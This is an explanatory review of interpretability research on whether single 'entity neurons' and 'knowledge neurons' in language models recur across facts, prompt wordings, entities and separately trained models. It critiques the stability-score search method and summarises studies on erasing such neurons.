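# Do entity neurons recur across facts, prompts, entities and language models?

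## What an entity neuron is and what it means for one to recur

An entity neuron is a single unit inside a language model that responds selectively to mentions of one entity, such as a person, a city or a novel. Researchers find candidates by recording the model's internal activity while it processes text about the entity. Some report that altering one such unit changes what the model outputs about that entity and little else. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for these neurons in seven models, using 200 well-known entities. How far such a finding generalises depends on what counts as "the same neuron", which depends on the workings of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

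### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits unusual names into several tokens. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

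Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each one adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Layers affect one another by reading from the stream and adding to it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

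In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The last token of a name is therefore the first position where the model has access to the whole name, and researchers usually record activations there. In "Barack Obama is married to", nothing the model computes at "Obama" can depend on "is married to", because those words come later.

### A neuron as a pair of vectors

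An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It has a reading vector **k** and a writing vector **v**, both as long as the residual stream vector **x**. The neuron's activation is a single number *a*, and the block's output is the sum of all its neurons' writes:

*a*ⱼ = σ(**k**ⱼ · **x**)

MLP output = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**v**ₙ

The dot product **k**ⱼ · **x** is large when the residual stream points in the direction that neuron *j* reads. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, commonly ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the interpretation of this formula as a memory, in which **k** is a key that the input may match and **v** is the value that a match retrieves.

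A neuron's writing vector is fixed after training, and only the amount of it varies from one input to the next. A neuron therefore cannot write "Michelle" when the prompt asks about Obama's wife and "Hawaii" when it asks about his birthplace. If one neuron helps with both answers, other parts of the model must derive them from the same vector.

Many recent models use a slightly more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the gated version, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B all use. It has two reading vectors, a gate **g** and a linear input **k**, and its activation is

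*a*ⱼ = Swish(**g**ⱼ · **x**) × (**k**ⱼ · **x**)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its writing vector from the stream. A "strong response" in such a model means an activation far from its usual value, in either direction.

### Facts as triples

Researchers who study factual recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

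In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used such prompts to find where in the model a subject affects the answer. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered a good part of the lost probability. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

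Geva and colleagues found that early MLP blocks in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes. When they converted GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" back into tokens, the top results included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In most of the cases they examined, attention blocks in higher layers then extracted the attribute that the relation called for. The early enrichment gives some reason to expect neurons that serve many facts about one entity, since it adds many attributes before attention extracts one. But many neurons that each add a single attribute could equally produce this enrichment.

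### The grandmother cell

The idea of one unit per entity is much older than language models. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person or thing, such as one's grandmother. The rival view is that the brain uses distributed representations, in which many cells together represent each thing and each cell helps represent many things. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended a version of the grandmother cell, citing recordings of cells that respond very selectively.

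Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that the hardest problem for this view is to specify which set of things a unit stands for. A grandmother is an easy case, but a slice of toast that Bowers ate one morning is harder, because he met it only once and so must have recognised it through his experience of other toast. A unit for toast in general would not distinguish kinds of bread or degrees of toasting, which matter in some contexts, and finer units would raise the same problem for narrower categories. They also objected that an experimenter could not establish that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. One of the recordings at issue came from a study of 850 cells, in which a single cell responded strongly to one face out of 27, and nobody could know how it would have responded to a 28th.

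Both objections also apply to language models, though the first is weaker there. Named entities do recur, and who Barack Obama is mostly depends on facts outside the model. But "Georgia" names both a country and an American state, and it is unclear in advance whether a neuron that responds to it stands for either place, both, or the word. The second objection applies in full, since every experiment uses a finite list of entities. A strict standard is also hard to meet in practice. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for neurons that respond exclusively to one medical diagnosis code in TabPFN, a model for tables of data. They found nothing above 0.73 on a selectivity scale from 0 to 1 and concluded that they had not identified any grandmother cells. "Entity neuron" is a weaker term, meaning only that a neuron responds selectively within the set of entities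 tested.

### What can recur

The claim that entity neurons "generalise" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues assign Barack Obama to neuron 10941 in layer 2. An experimenter can keep the entity fixed and vary the fact, to see whether that neuron responds in prompts about Obama's party as well as his spouse. She can also keep the fact and change the wording, from "The spouse of Barack Obama is named" to "Barack Obama is married to". Or she can replace the name with a misspelling, its form in another script, or a description such as "the 44th president of the United States".

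A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. One tied only to the fact of Obama's marriage would still respond when the prompt is reworded, but not when the prompt is about his birthplace. A token detector, which responds to a particular token or short run of tokens whatever it refers to, would respond to every fact and wording that includes the token "Obama". It would also respond to "Michelle Obama" and miss "the 44th president". Testing more facts and prompts that contain "Obama" therefore cannot distinguish a token detector from a neuron that tracks Barack Obama.

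The search method can generalise even when no neuron recurs. For example, the procedure that picks out neuron 10941 for Obama returns a different neuron, in a different layer, for Paris. The natural measure of this kind of generalisation is the share of entities for which the search succeeds, which may be lower for obscure entities than for famous ones.

One neuron can also serve many entities. This is the most general kind of neuron in the everyday sense, but it counts against the idea of an entity neuron. A neuron that responds equally to Obama, Lincoln and Angela Merkel might help the model with facts about heads of government, but it cannot single out Obama. There are also intermediate cases, such as a neuron that responds to both a country and its historical predecessor, and these raise the toast problem again.

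The remaining sense is recurrence across models, meaning that a separately trained model has a neuron that does for Obama what neuron 10941 does in Qwen2.5-7B. Looking up neuron 10941 in the other model will not show whether it has such a neuron.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another model

For example, suppose network A has two hidden ReLU units. Its first input is 1 if the text names Obama and 0 otherwise, and its second input is 1 if the text names Paris and 0 otherwise. Its two outputs are scores for "politician" and "France". Network B is a copy of network A with the positions of the two units swapped, and each unit keeps its reading and writing vectors.

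| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Activations for "Obama" | Output for "Obama" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | reads Obama, writes (2, 0) | reads Paris, writes (0, 5) | 1 and 0 | (2, 0) |
| Network B | reads Paris, writes (0, 5) | reads Obama, writes (2, 0) | 0 and 1 | (2, 0) |

A and B produce the same output for every input, because the output is a sum and *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ equals *a*₂**v**₂ + *a*₁**v**₁. But someone who compared unit 1 of A with unit 1 of B would wrongly conclude that B has no Obama neuron.

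*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the same result for a hidden layer of any width. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a layer of *M* neurons has *M*! equivalent orderings. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has more than 18,000 neurons. Training doesn't favour any of these orderings, because in a fully connected network the training objective keeps the same value when any two neurons in a hidden layer trade places (*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, 2023). So nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights put similar neurons in the same positions, even if both use the same data. Layers, however, run in a fixed sequence, so "early" and "late" keep some meaning from one model to another.

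Like its number, the sign and size of a gated neuron's activation are arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze observe that reversing the signs of both **k** and **v** leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, so a neuron with large positive activations for Obama in one model could have a perfect counterpart with large negative ones in another. Doubling **k** and halving **v** also leaves the output unchanged. Comparing the vectors entry by entry doesn't help either. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

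To count as the same neuron, neurons in separately trained models must behave the same way, meaning that they respond to the same texts, up to sign and scale, or that changing them has the same effect on the output. Research on universal neurons, whose activations correlate strongly with those of some neuron in each of several separately trained models, uses the first criterion. The requirement also applies to models that share a brand name. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that the different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 are separate training runs, not one model rescaled.

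The exception is a fine-tuned model, whose neurons can be compared by number with those of the original. Fine-tuning, for instance to make a model follow instructions, adjusts the original's finished weights without shuffling its neurons. Neuron 10941 in layer 2 of the fine-tuned model is therefore an adjusted version of neuron 10941 in layer 2 of the original. It may no longer respond to the same entity, since fine-tuning could in principle have given it a new use.

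### Responding to an entity and mattering for recall

All of the senses above can apply to a neuron's responses or to its causal role, and the two can differ. A neuron may respond to every mention of Obama even though later layers don't use its output. Other neurons may also produce much the same output, so that removing this one doesn't harm the model's performance. Conversely, removing a neuron may destroy the model's answers about Obama only because the model relies on that neuron for all text. To show that a neuron matters for recall about an entity, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activation and find that answers about that entity change while answers about other entities stay roughly the same.

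Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this gap exists for grammar. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of the language model BERT. They ranked neurons by how much information they carried about attributes such as number and gender, then altered the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The neurons that carried the information and the neurons that the model used overlapped but were not identical. A simple ranking method that did not excel at finding informative neurons was the best at finding neurons the model used.

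Wu and colleagues tested neurons selective for concepts that include people and cities. Fixing the most selective single neurons at a set activation degraded the model's output and did not bring out the concept, whereas adding a direction spread over many units did steer the text. In a representative model, the gap between a neuron's responses to its own concept and to others was about six times the spread of those responses on the data used to pick the neuron, but about twice the spread on new data. On the new data, several concepts scored below a baseline of made-up concepts, so any high scores they had on the original data came from picking the neurons on that data.

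## How a candidate neuron is found for an entity

Yona and colleagues found neuron 10941 for Barack Obama without comparing him with anyone else. They looked for the neuron whose activation at his name is far from its usual value and also nearly the same from one prompt to the next. The search has five steps:

1. They put the name into templates of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", which gives prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The reputation of Barack Obama".
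2. They run the model on each prompt and record the activation *a* of every MLP neuron, in every layer, at the last token of the name.
3. They standardise each activation. To do this, they run 399 generic fragments, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and compute each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over them. The standardised activation is *z* = (*a* − μ) / (σ + ε).
4. They give each neuron a stability score, computed over the prompts about this one entity.
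5. They take the neuron with the highest score in the whole model. This is the entity cell.

The stability score is

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z* + ε)

where ε is 0.000001 and prevents division by zero.

Standardising puts all neurons on a common scale. If a neuron averages 0.2 on the generic fragments with a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5.2 is ten standard deviations above its average, so its *z* is 10. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron ten standard deviations below its average scores just as well, which suits gated neurons, whose sign is arbitrary. Apart from ε, the score is the squared mean divided by the spread, so stronger and steadier responses score higher.

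The templates use the same attributes for every entity, including "market share", "legal status" and "main competitor", so some prompts are odd, such as "The market share of Helen of Troy". This does little harm because the attributes serve to vary the context.

The formula doesn't compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responds equally to every personal name could be chosen for Obama if it responds strongly and steadily. The generic fragments offer limited protection against this. Yona and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify the token position for the baseline readings. If they come from the last token of each fragment, many come from small words such as "in", and almost any name would look unusual by comparison.

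### Where the top neurons lie

Yona and colleagues ran the search on PopQA-200, a set of 200 entities from PopQA, a public collection of factual questions. They sorted the entities into 48 people, 82 locations, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. The categories are loose, with Thor and Apollo classed as people and Budapest as "other".

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons lie in layers 0 to 5, out of 28 layers. Counting the entries in their published list gives the full profile:

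| Layer | People | Locations | Organisations | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 18 | 59 |
| 2 | 15 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 62 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 to 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 200 top neurons, 198 are in the first six layers, compared with about 43 if they were spread evenly over all the layers. Layers 1 and 2 alone hold 121. The two exceptions are the neurons for the titles "Power", in layer 22, and "Saw", in layer 27.

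### Two prompts or a hundred

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score very sensitive to small differences between prompts. Suppose there are only two prompts, and one neuron has standardised activations of 10 and 8. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 81. A second neuron has activations of 3.00 and 3.02. Its mean is 3.01 and its standard deviation is 0.01, so it scores about 906. That is about eleven times the first neuron's score, even though the second neuron's mean is only a third as large. If both activations were exactly 3, only ε would be left in the denominator, and the score would be nine million.

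How much this matters depends on the number of prompts, for which the paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. According to the appendix, the full template list used in the runs contains 100 attributes, but *K* = 2 questions per entity are used "for localization and causal checks". The limitations section also gives the figure as two, with a warning that this can make results for individual entities unstable. The search may draw two prompts from the 100 templates, or it may use all 100 while only the causal checks use two.

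A rough calculation shows how much the number of prompts matters. Qwen2.5-7B has somewhat more than half a million MLP neurons. Suppose that all of them are unrelated to the entity and that their standardised activations are independent random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two prompts, about 300 of these neurons would score above 1,000 because their two draws happened to be nearly equal. A real entity neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would typically score about 200 and rank below all of them. With 100 prompts, the real neuron would score about 100, and the unrelated neurons would probably all score below 1.

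Both prompts end in the same name, so much of the neuron's input is the same each time. This makes its two activations more likely to be nearly equal than if they were independent draws. A high score with *K* = 2 is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds strongly to the entity.

But the published top neurons can't all be accidents of this kind. They are almost all in the first six of the model's 28 layers, whereas accidental matches among similar neurons would turn up in every layer. The instruction-tuned version of the model also has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and an accidental match to within a hundredth of a standard deviation would probably not survive even small changes to the weights. So the search picks up something systematic, though it could be the steadiness of early layers as much as the identity of the entity.

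Repeating the search with different pairs of templates and counting how often the same neuron ranks first would show how stable the ranking is. As a related precaution, Wu and colleagues always choose a neuron on one part of the data in their audit and score it on another. Here, that would mean finding the top neuron with some attributes and reporting its stability on the others.

### Why early layers may have an advantage

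Yona and colleagues describe the concentration in early layers as "not imposed by the architecture". This is true in that every layer has the same number of neurons and the search covers them all. But the score and the templates could together favour early layers, although this is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result.

All the prompts about one entity end in the same tokens. "The origin of Paris" and "The reputation of Paris" differ only in the attribute, and the vector that enters layer 0 at "Paris" is identical in both. The attribute can affect a neuron at that position only through attention, which has been applied once before a neuron in layer 0 and 21 times before a neuron in layer 20. The token before the name is always "of", so an attention head that reads only the previous token brings in the same information for every prompt.

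Neurons in later layers can therefore vary more with the attribute, and the score divides by that variation. Suppose an early neuron and a late neuron both have a mean *z* of 6, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. They score 360 and 36, and the late neuron would need a mean of about 19 to match the early one's score. Standardising against generic text doesn't remove the early neuron's advantage. It corrects for neurons with larger activations overall, but most of an early-layer neuron's ordinary variation comes from the current token, which the prompts hold fixed.

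Other research supports the premise, though not the whole argument. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) examined next-token predictions read from intermediate layers. Early layers mostly favoured very common tokens. Among layer 1's top guesses of the most common kind, about 80% had changed by the final layer. The paper attributes this to the input not yet having passed through enough attention layers to gather its context.

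*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the vectors of the same token in different contexts. The number of dimensions along which these vectors varied grew and then shrank in the early layers, then stayed roughly stable. Context evidently begins to separate the vectors within the first few layers. But the number of dimensions doesn't measure how much the vectors vary, and it doesn't keep growing with depth, so the vectors in late layers may vary less across contexts than the simple argument implies.

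It also makes sense for real entity neurons to be in early layers, because a model has to join the pieces of a split name before it can use what it has learned about the person. *Token Distillation* (2025) presents a method for replacing the pieces of a split word with a single new token. It trains the new token's vector to reproduce the internal states that the separate pieces produce, and targets taken after only the fourth layer gave good results. Much of the joining is therefore done by then, so layers 1 to 4 are where one would expect neurons that recognise the joined name.

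The distribution of the top neurons across layers also counts against a pure artefact. If only low variation mattered, layer 0 should have the most top neurons, since it has the least context mixed in. It has only 16 of the 200, and none of those passed the automated checks that Yona and colleagues later used to decide which cells to trust. With the same score and templates, the search also gave broader and deeper distributions in four models from other families.

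Running the same search on ordinary words, with prompts such as "The origin of bread" and "The reputation of chairs", would separate these explanations. Yona and colleagues limited their study to PopQA entities. If the top neurons for "bread" and "chairs" were also in layers 0 to 5, the early position would reflect how the model processes words in general, or how the score works on them, rather than anything particular to entities. If they were spread over all the layers, the early concentration would be a real property of named entities.

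PopQA-200 contains something close to this control. More than twenty of its film, television and music titles are single ordinary words, such as "It", "Up", "Lost", "Drive", "Heart" and "Rent". The prompt "The origin of Up" doesn't establish that "Up" is a film. All of these titles except "Power" and "Saw" have their top neuron in layers 0 to 5. This suggests that the top neuron can be in an early layer even when the prompt doesn't clearly identify the entity. The evidence is imperfect because the capital letter may be enough for the model to treat the word as a title.

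### Rankings that compare entities with one another

Most other methods rank a neuron by how differently it responds to different classes of input, such as languages, emotions or diagnoses. In the earlier example, suppose the neuron with activations of 10 and 8 stays near zero for every other entity, while the one with 3.00 and 3.02 has activations of about 3 for every name. A method that compares responses across entities would rank the first neuron higher, but the stability score ranks the second higher, even though it is useless for telling Obama from anyone else.

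A margin score would reverse this. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) assigns each neuron to the emotion it responds to most and scores it by the gap between its responses to that emotion and to the runner-up. Applied to average activations for entities, this gives the first neuron about 9 and the second about 0. The paper uses the margin rather than three alternative rankings because neurons selected by margin had stronger effects when altered. But for entities, the result would depend heavily on which other entities are on the list. A neuron for the token "Obama" would have a large margin if the list left out Michelle Obama.

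*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks neurons by average precision, a measure used to evaluate search engines. For each neuron, it sorts all the sentences from highest to lowest activation and checks how close to the top the sentences about the concept appear. If two of 400 prompts are about Obama and they come first and second, the neuron scores 1. If they come first and fourth, it scores the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75. Only the order matters, so a near-tie between two activations gives no advantage. Sorting from highest to lowest misses neurons that respond to the concept with strongly negative activations, though the stability score would catch them.

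Research on language-specific neurons often uses entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. LAPE computes how often a neuron is active in each language and selects neurons that are active mainly in a few. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects neurons whose activation distributions for different languages overlap little, and records whether each neuron belongs to one language or several. A similar record would be useful for entities, since a neuron may respond to a small group of them. The study sampled 100,000 tokens per language, far more data than 100 short prompts provide for an entity.

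Knauer and Rodner, who searched for grandmother cells in a model for tables of data, measured strength and exclusivity separately. They first compute the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Let *p* be the fraction of all neurons that have at least as much mutual information with the concept as this one. Then

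surprisal = −log *p*

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of its surprisals for all concepts

A neuron's surprisal and selectivity can differ sharply. In one of the four prediction tasks, the neuron with the best combined result had the highest possible surprisal, 7.74, but a selectivity of only 0.30. No other neuron was more informative about its concept, transport accidents, but most of its total surprisal came from other diagnoses. The best neuron-concept pairs were statistically significant in two of the four tasks.

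Knauer and Rodner point out that selectivity also depends on how many concepts are tested. A neuron unrelated to a concept still has an average surprisal of 1 for it, and these amounts add up across concepts. In a test with 200 entities, a neuron that ranked first among half a million for Obama would have a surprisal of about 13 for him. If it was unrelated to the other 199, its selectivity would be roughly 13 / (13 + 199), or 0.06. This value can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.73 that Knauer and Rodner found on a different set of concepts.

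A further option is to change what the entity is compared with. *Localising recognition* looks for a small set of neurons that separate entities known to the model from unknown ones. The idea came from earlier work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into learned directions. One of those directions becomes active at the last token of any known entity. A neuron with this role could respond strongly and steadily to Obama, Paris and *Toy Story* alike, and so rank high for stability on all of them. Only a comparison with other known entities would exclude it, since it would stay inactive for any made-up names added to the baseline.

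The choice of ranking can change a study's conclusions, as Wu and colleagues found for neurons that respond to numbers. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with a number's size, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number grows. When they used a ranking that also allowed for curved responses, they found neurons in all 17 models whose activation peaks at intermediate numbers. The first ranking was unlikely to identify these neurons because a response that rises and then falls has little linear correlation with size.

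Their results for language also depended on how they ranked neurons. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's loss, removing the top Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the top English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how strongly they respond to each language, and each test was significant in seven of the nine. The stability score is closer to this second ranking because it uses only a neuron's responses.

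## Do the same neurons serve different facts and differently worded prompts?

The stability search can't show by itself that one neuron serves many facts about an entity, because it selects neurons that respond steadily across attributes. Any neuron it returns for Obama will have responded similarly to "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The reputation of Barack Obama".

Some of this steadiness would hold for any neuron. Words after the name can't affect activations at the name, and words before it usually make only a small difference in early layers. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls facts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) computed the residual stream at the same token twice, once with its full context and once with at most nine preceding tokens. In layer 0, the cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way) was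 above 0.9, though often below 0.95.

A neuron's response at the name is therefore weak evidence about which facts it serves. A better test is whether the same neuron raises the probability of "Hawaii" after "Barack Obama was born in" and of "Michelle" after "Barack Obama is married to".

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, an influential early attempt to trace answers to single neurons, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) started from facts rather than entities. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. A prompt for the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) could be "The capital of Ireland is ___". They called the neurons that contribute most to the right answer "knowledge neurons" and looked for them with integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for a network's output among its parts.

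Let *a* be a neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(*x*) be the probability of the right answer when the experimenter fixes this neuron at *x*. The neuron's attribution score is

Attr = *a* × ∫₀¹ P′(*ta*) d*t*

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. For a single neuron the total is simply P(*a*) − P(0). If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.42 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.12. In practice, Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and not at the subject's name.

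A neuron can score well on one prompt because of the prompt's grammar or vocabulary, so they filtered the neurons by comparing different prompts for the same fact. Their facts came from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written prompts with about nine per relation on average in the part they used. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the top score. They then kept only the neurons selected in more than 70% of the prompts for that fact, or at least seven out of nine. Finally, they adjusted the 70% cutoff for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

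Knowledge neurons recur across paraphrases because this procedure discards neurons that don't, and the researchers set a target for the small number of neurons per fact. The final cutoff for each relation is more informative. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the procedure in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* and listed cutoffs between 52% and 81% for six relations. At the lowest cutoff, a neuron had to pass in only about half of the prompts.

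The neurons affect the answers. When Dai and colleagues set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled them, it rose by 31%. For comparison, they ranked neurons by activation alone and applied the same filter. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

### How many neurons two facts have in common

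Dai and colleagues also counted how many knowledge neurons pairs of facts share:

| Average number of neurons | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| For one fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| In common, same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| In common, different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Ireland and France, share about 30% of their neurons. Two facts with different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average, but they would share about 0.0005 if each fact's neurons were drawn at random from BERT's 36,864. Part of the excess must arise because most knowledge neurons lie in the top layers, so facts draw mostly from a smaller pool.

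The figure of 0.09 can't be used to determine whether the same neurons serve many facts about one entity, because it is an average over pairs of facts with different relations, and most of those pairs presumably have different subjects too. The relevant comparison would be between facts about the same subject, such as Ireland's capital and Ireland's continent, but Dai and colleagues don't report it separately.

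The overlap within a relation is also ambiguous. Kuwait and Japan are both in Asia, so a neuron that promotes the word "Asia" would count as shared between these two facts even if it had nothing to do with the relation "continent".

For each fact, Dai and colleagues also collected web texts containing both the subject and the answer, and others selected only for containing the subject. They blanked out the answer in the first group and a random word in the second. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 in the first group and 0.019 in the second, compared with −0.018 for random text. So these neurons barely respond when a text merely mentions the subject.

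The missing word may not fully explain the difference between the groups. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 for "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 for a text about enjoying a Dublin experience in "Ireland's famed city", although "Dublin" was the missing word in both. Neurons that only promote "Dublin" should be active wherever it belongs in the blank, so these neurons apparently also depend on whether the text expresses the relation.

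### When the wording changes

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped the filter and measured how far the neurons for differently worded prompts agree. They used 27,610 ParaRel facts and three models that predict the next token: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they found a separate set of neurons for every prompt and computed a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one prompt / neurons found for any prompt

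For example, suppose three prompts yield the sets {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, E, F} and {A, G, H, I}. Two of the nine different neurons, A and B, appear more than once, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. A stricter version that counts only neurons found for every prompt would give 1/9, or 0.11. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version to allow for errors in finding the neurons.

They called a fact consistent if it scored above 0.1 and inconsistent if it scored below. So that the results wouldn't depend on one attribution method, they used three, all based on integrated gradients. One is the version that *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) adopted after comparing how precisely different methods locate knowledge neurons. In LLaMA3-8b, all three methods classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7b and 42% for GPT-2.

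Even the facts classed as consistent had low consistency scores. In LLaMA3-8b their average score was between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the method, so more than four fifths of their neurons appeared for only one prompt. Facts with the same relation can also fall into different classes. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the position held by Suleiman I is a consistent fact, and the position held by the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus is an inconsistent one.

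However, a fact with a low score can still have neurons that recur across all its prompts. Suppose each of eight prompts yields 14 neurons, of which four appear for every prompt and ten appear for that prompt alone. The score is 4 / (4 + 80), or 0.05, so the fact counts as inconsistent, even though the filter of Dai and colleagues would keep exactly those four shared neurons.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues is less open to this objection. They erased the neurons found for one prompt by setting the corresponding MLP weights to zero, then measured how well the erasure worked on that prompt and on rephrased versions of it. They also measured how well answers to unrelated prompts survived, and how much the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For LLaMA3-8b, the results were:

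| Facts and neurons erased | Same prompt | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one prompt | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one prompt | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all prompts | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

The score of 0.04 should be compared with 0.34 rather than 1, because erasing the neurons often failed even on the prompt used to find them. Erasure worked about as well on rephrased prompts as on the original for consistent facts, but almost none of its effect carried over for inconsistent facts. If a few shared neurons had produced the answer in every wording, erasing one prompt's set would have removed them and affected the other prompts too. The other two models show the same pattern, with scores on rephrased prompts of 0.09 against 0.47 in GPT-2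 and 0.11 against 0.34 in LLaMA2-7b.

Erasing the neurons for all the prompts did carry over, but at a high cost. The model's perplexity doubled, and many unrelated answers changed.

### Neurons that belong to the prompt

Chen and colleagues propose that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons are associated with the prompt rather than the fact. They call this query localisation ("query" is their word for a prompt). In this hypothesis, different wordings of a fact correspond to different neurons, and the attention blocks select which of these become active for a given wording.

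To test the first part, they suppressed or amplified several sets of neurons and measured how much the answer's probability changed. A prompt's own neurons had a large effect for both consistent and inconsistent facts. Neurons from rephrased prompts had a much smaller effect for inconsistent facts, especially the neurons common to all the other prompts. The effect fell less for consistent facts.

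For the second part, they reduced the attention scores at positions in the text that receive a lot of attention. This lowered the activations of the prompt's own knowledge neurons, while the activations of neurons from rephrased prompts and randomly chosen neurons changed little. The result fits the proposal but isn't very surprising, because the method had picked the prompt's own neurons for their contribution to the answer in this context, so they are the most likely to depend on information that attention brings in.

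The editing method that Chen and colleagues then built also complicates their account. It gives each neuron a score based on all the wordings of a fact:

score = 0.7 × mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the neuron's activation score across the prompts. They erased every neuron that scored more than 30% of the maximum. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, this raised the result on rephrased prompts from 0.04 to 0.30, as high as for consistent facts. The score for unrelated prompts was 0.88, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So even inconsistent facts seem to have some neurons that matter across wordings, which a search based on one prompt largely misses.

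Like the stability score that Yona and colleagues use, this score rises with a neuron's mean and falls with its standard deviation, but it subtracts the standard deviation instead of dividing by it. A weak neuron therefore can't rank first just because its values barely differ between prompts. A neuron with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 6.0, and one with a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2.1. The stability score ranks the second neuron higher.

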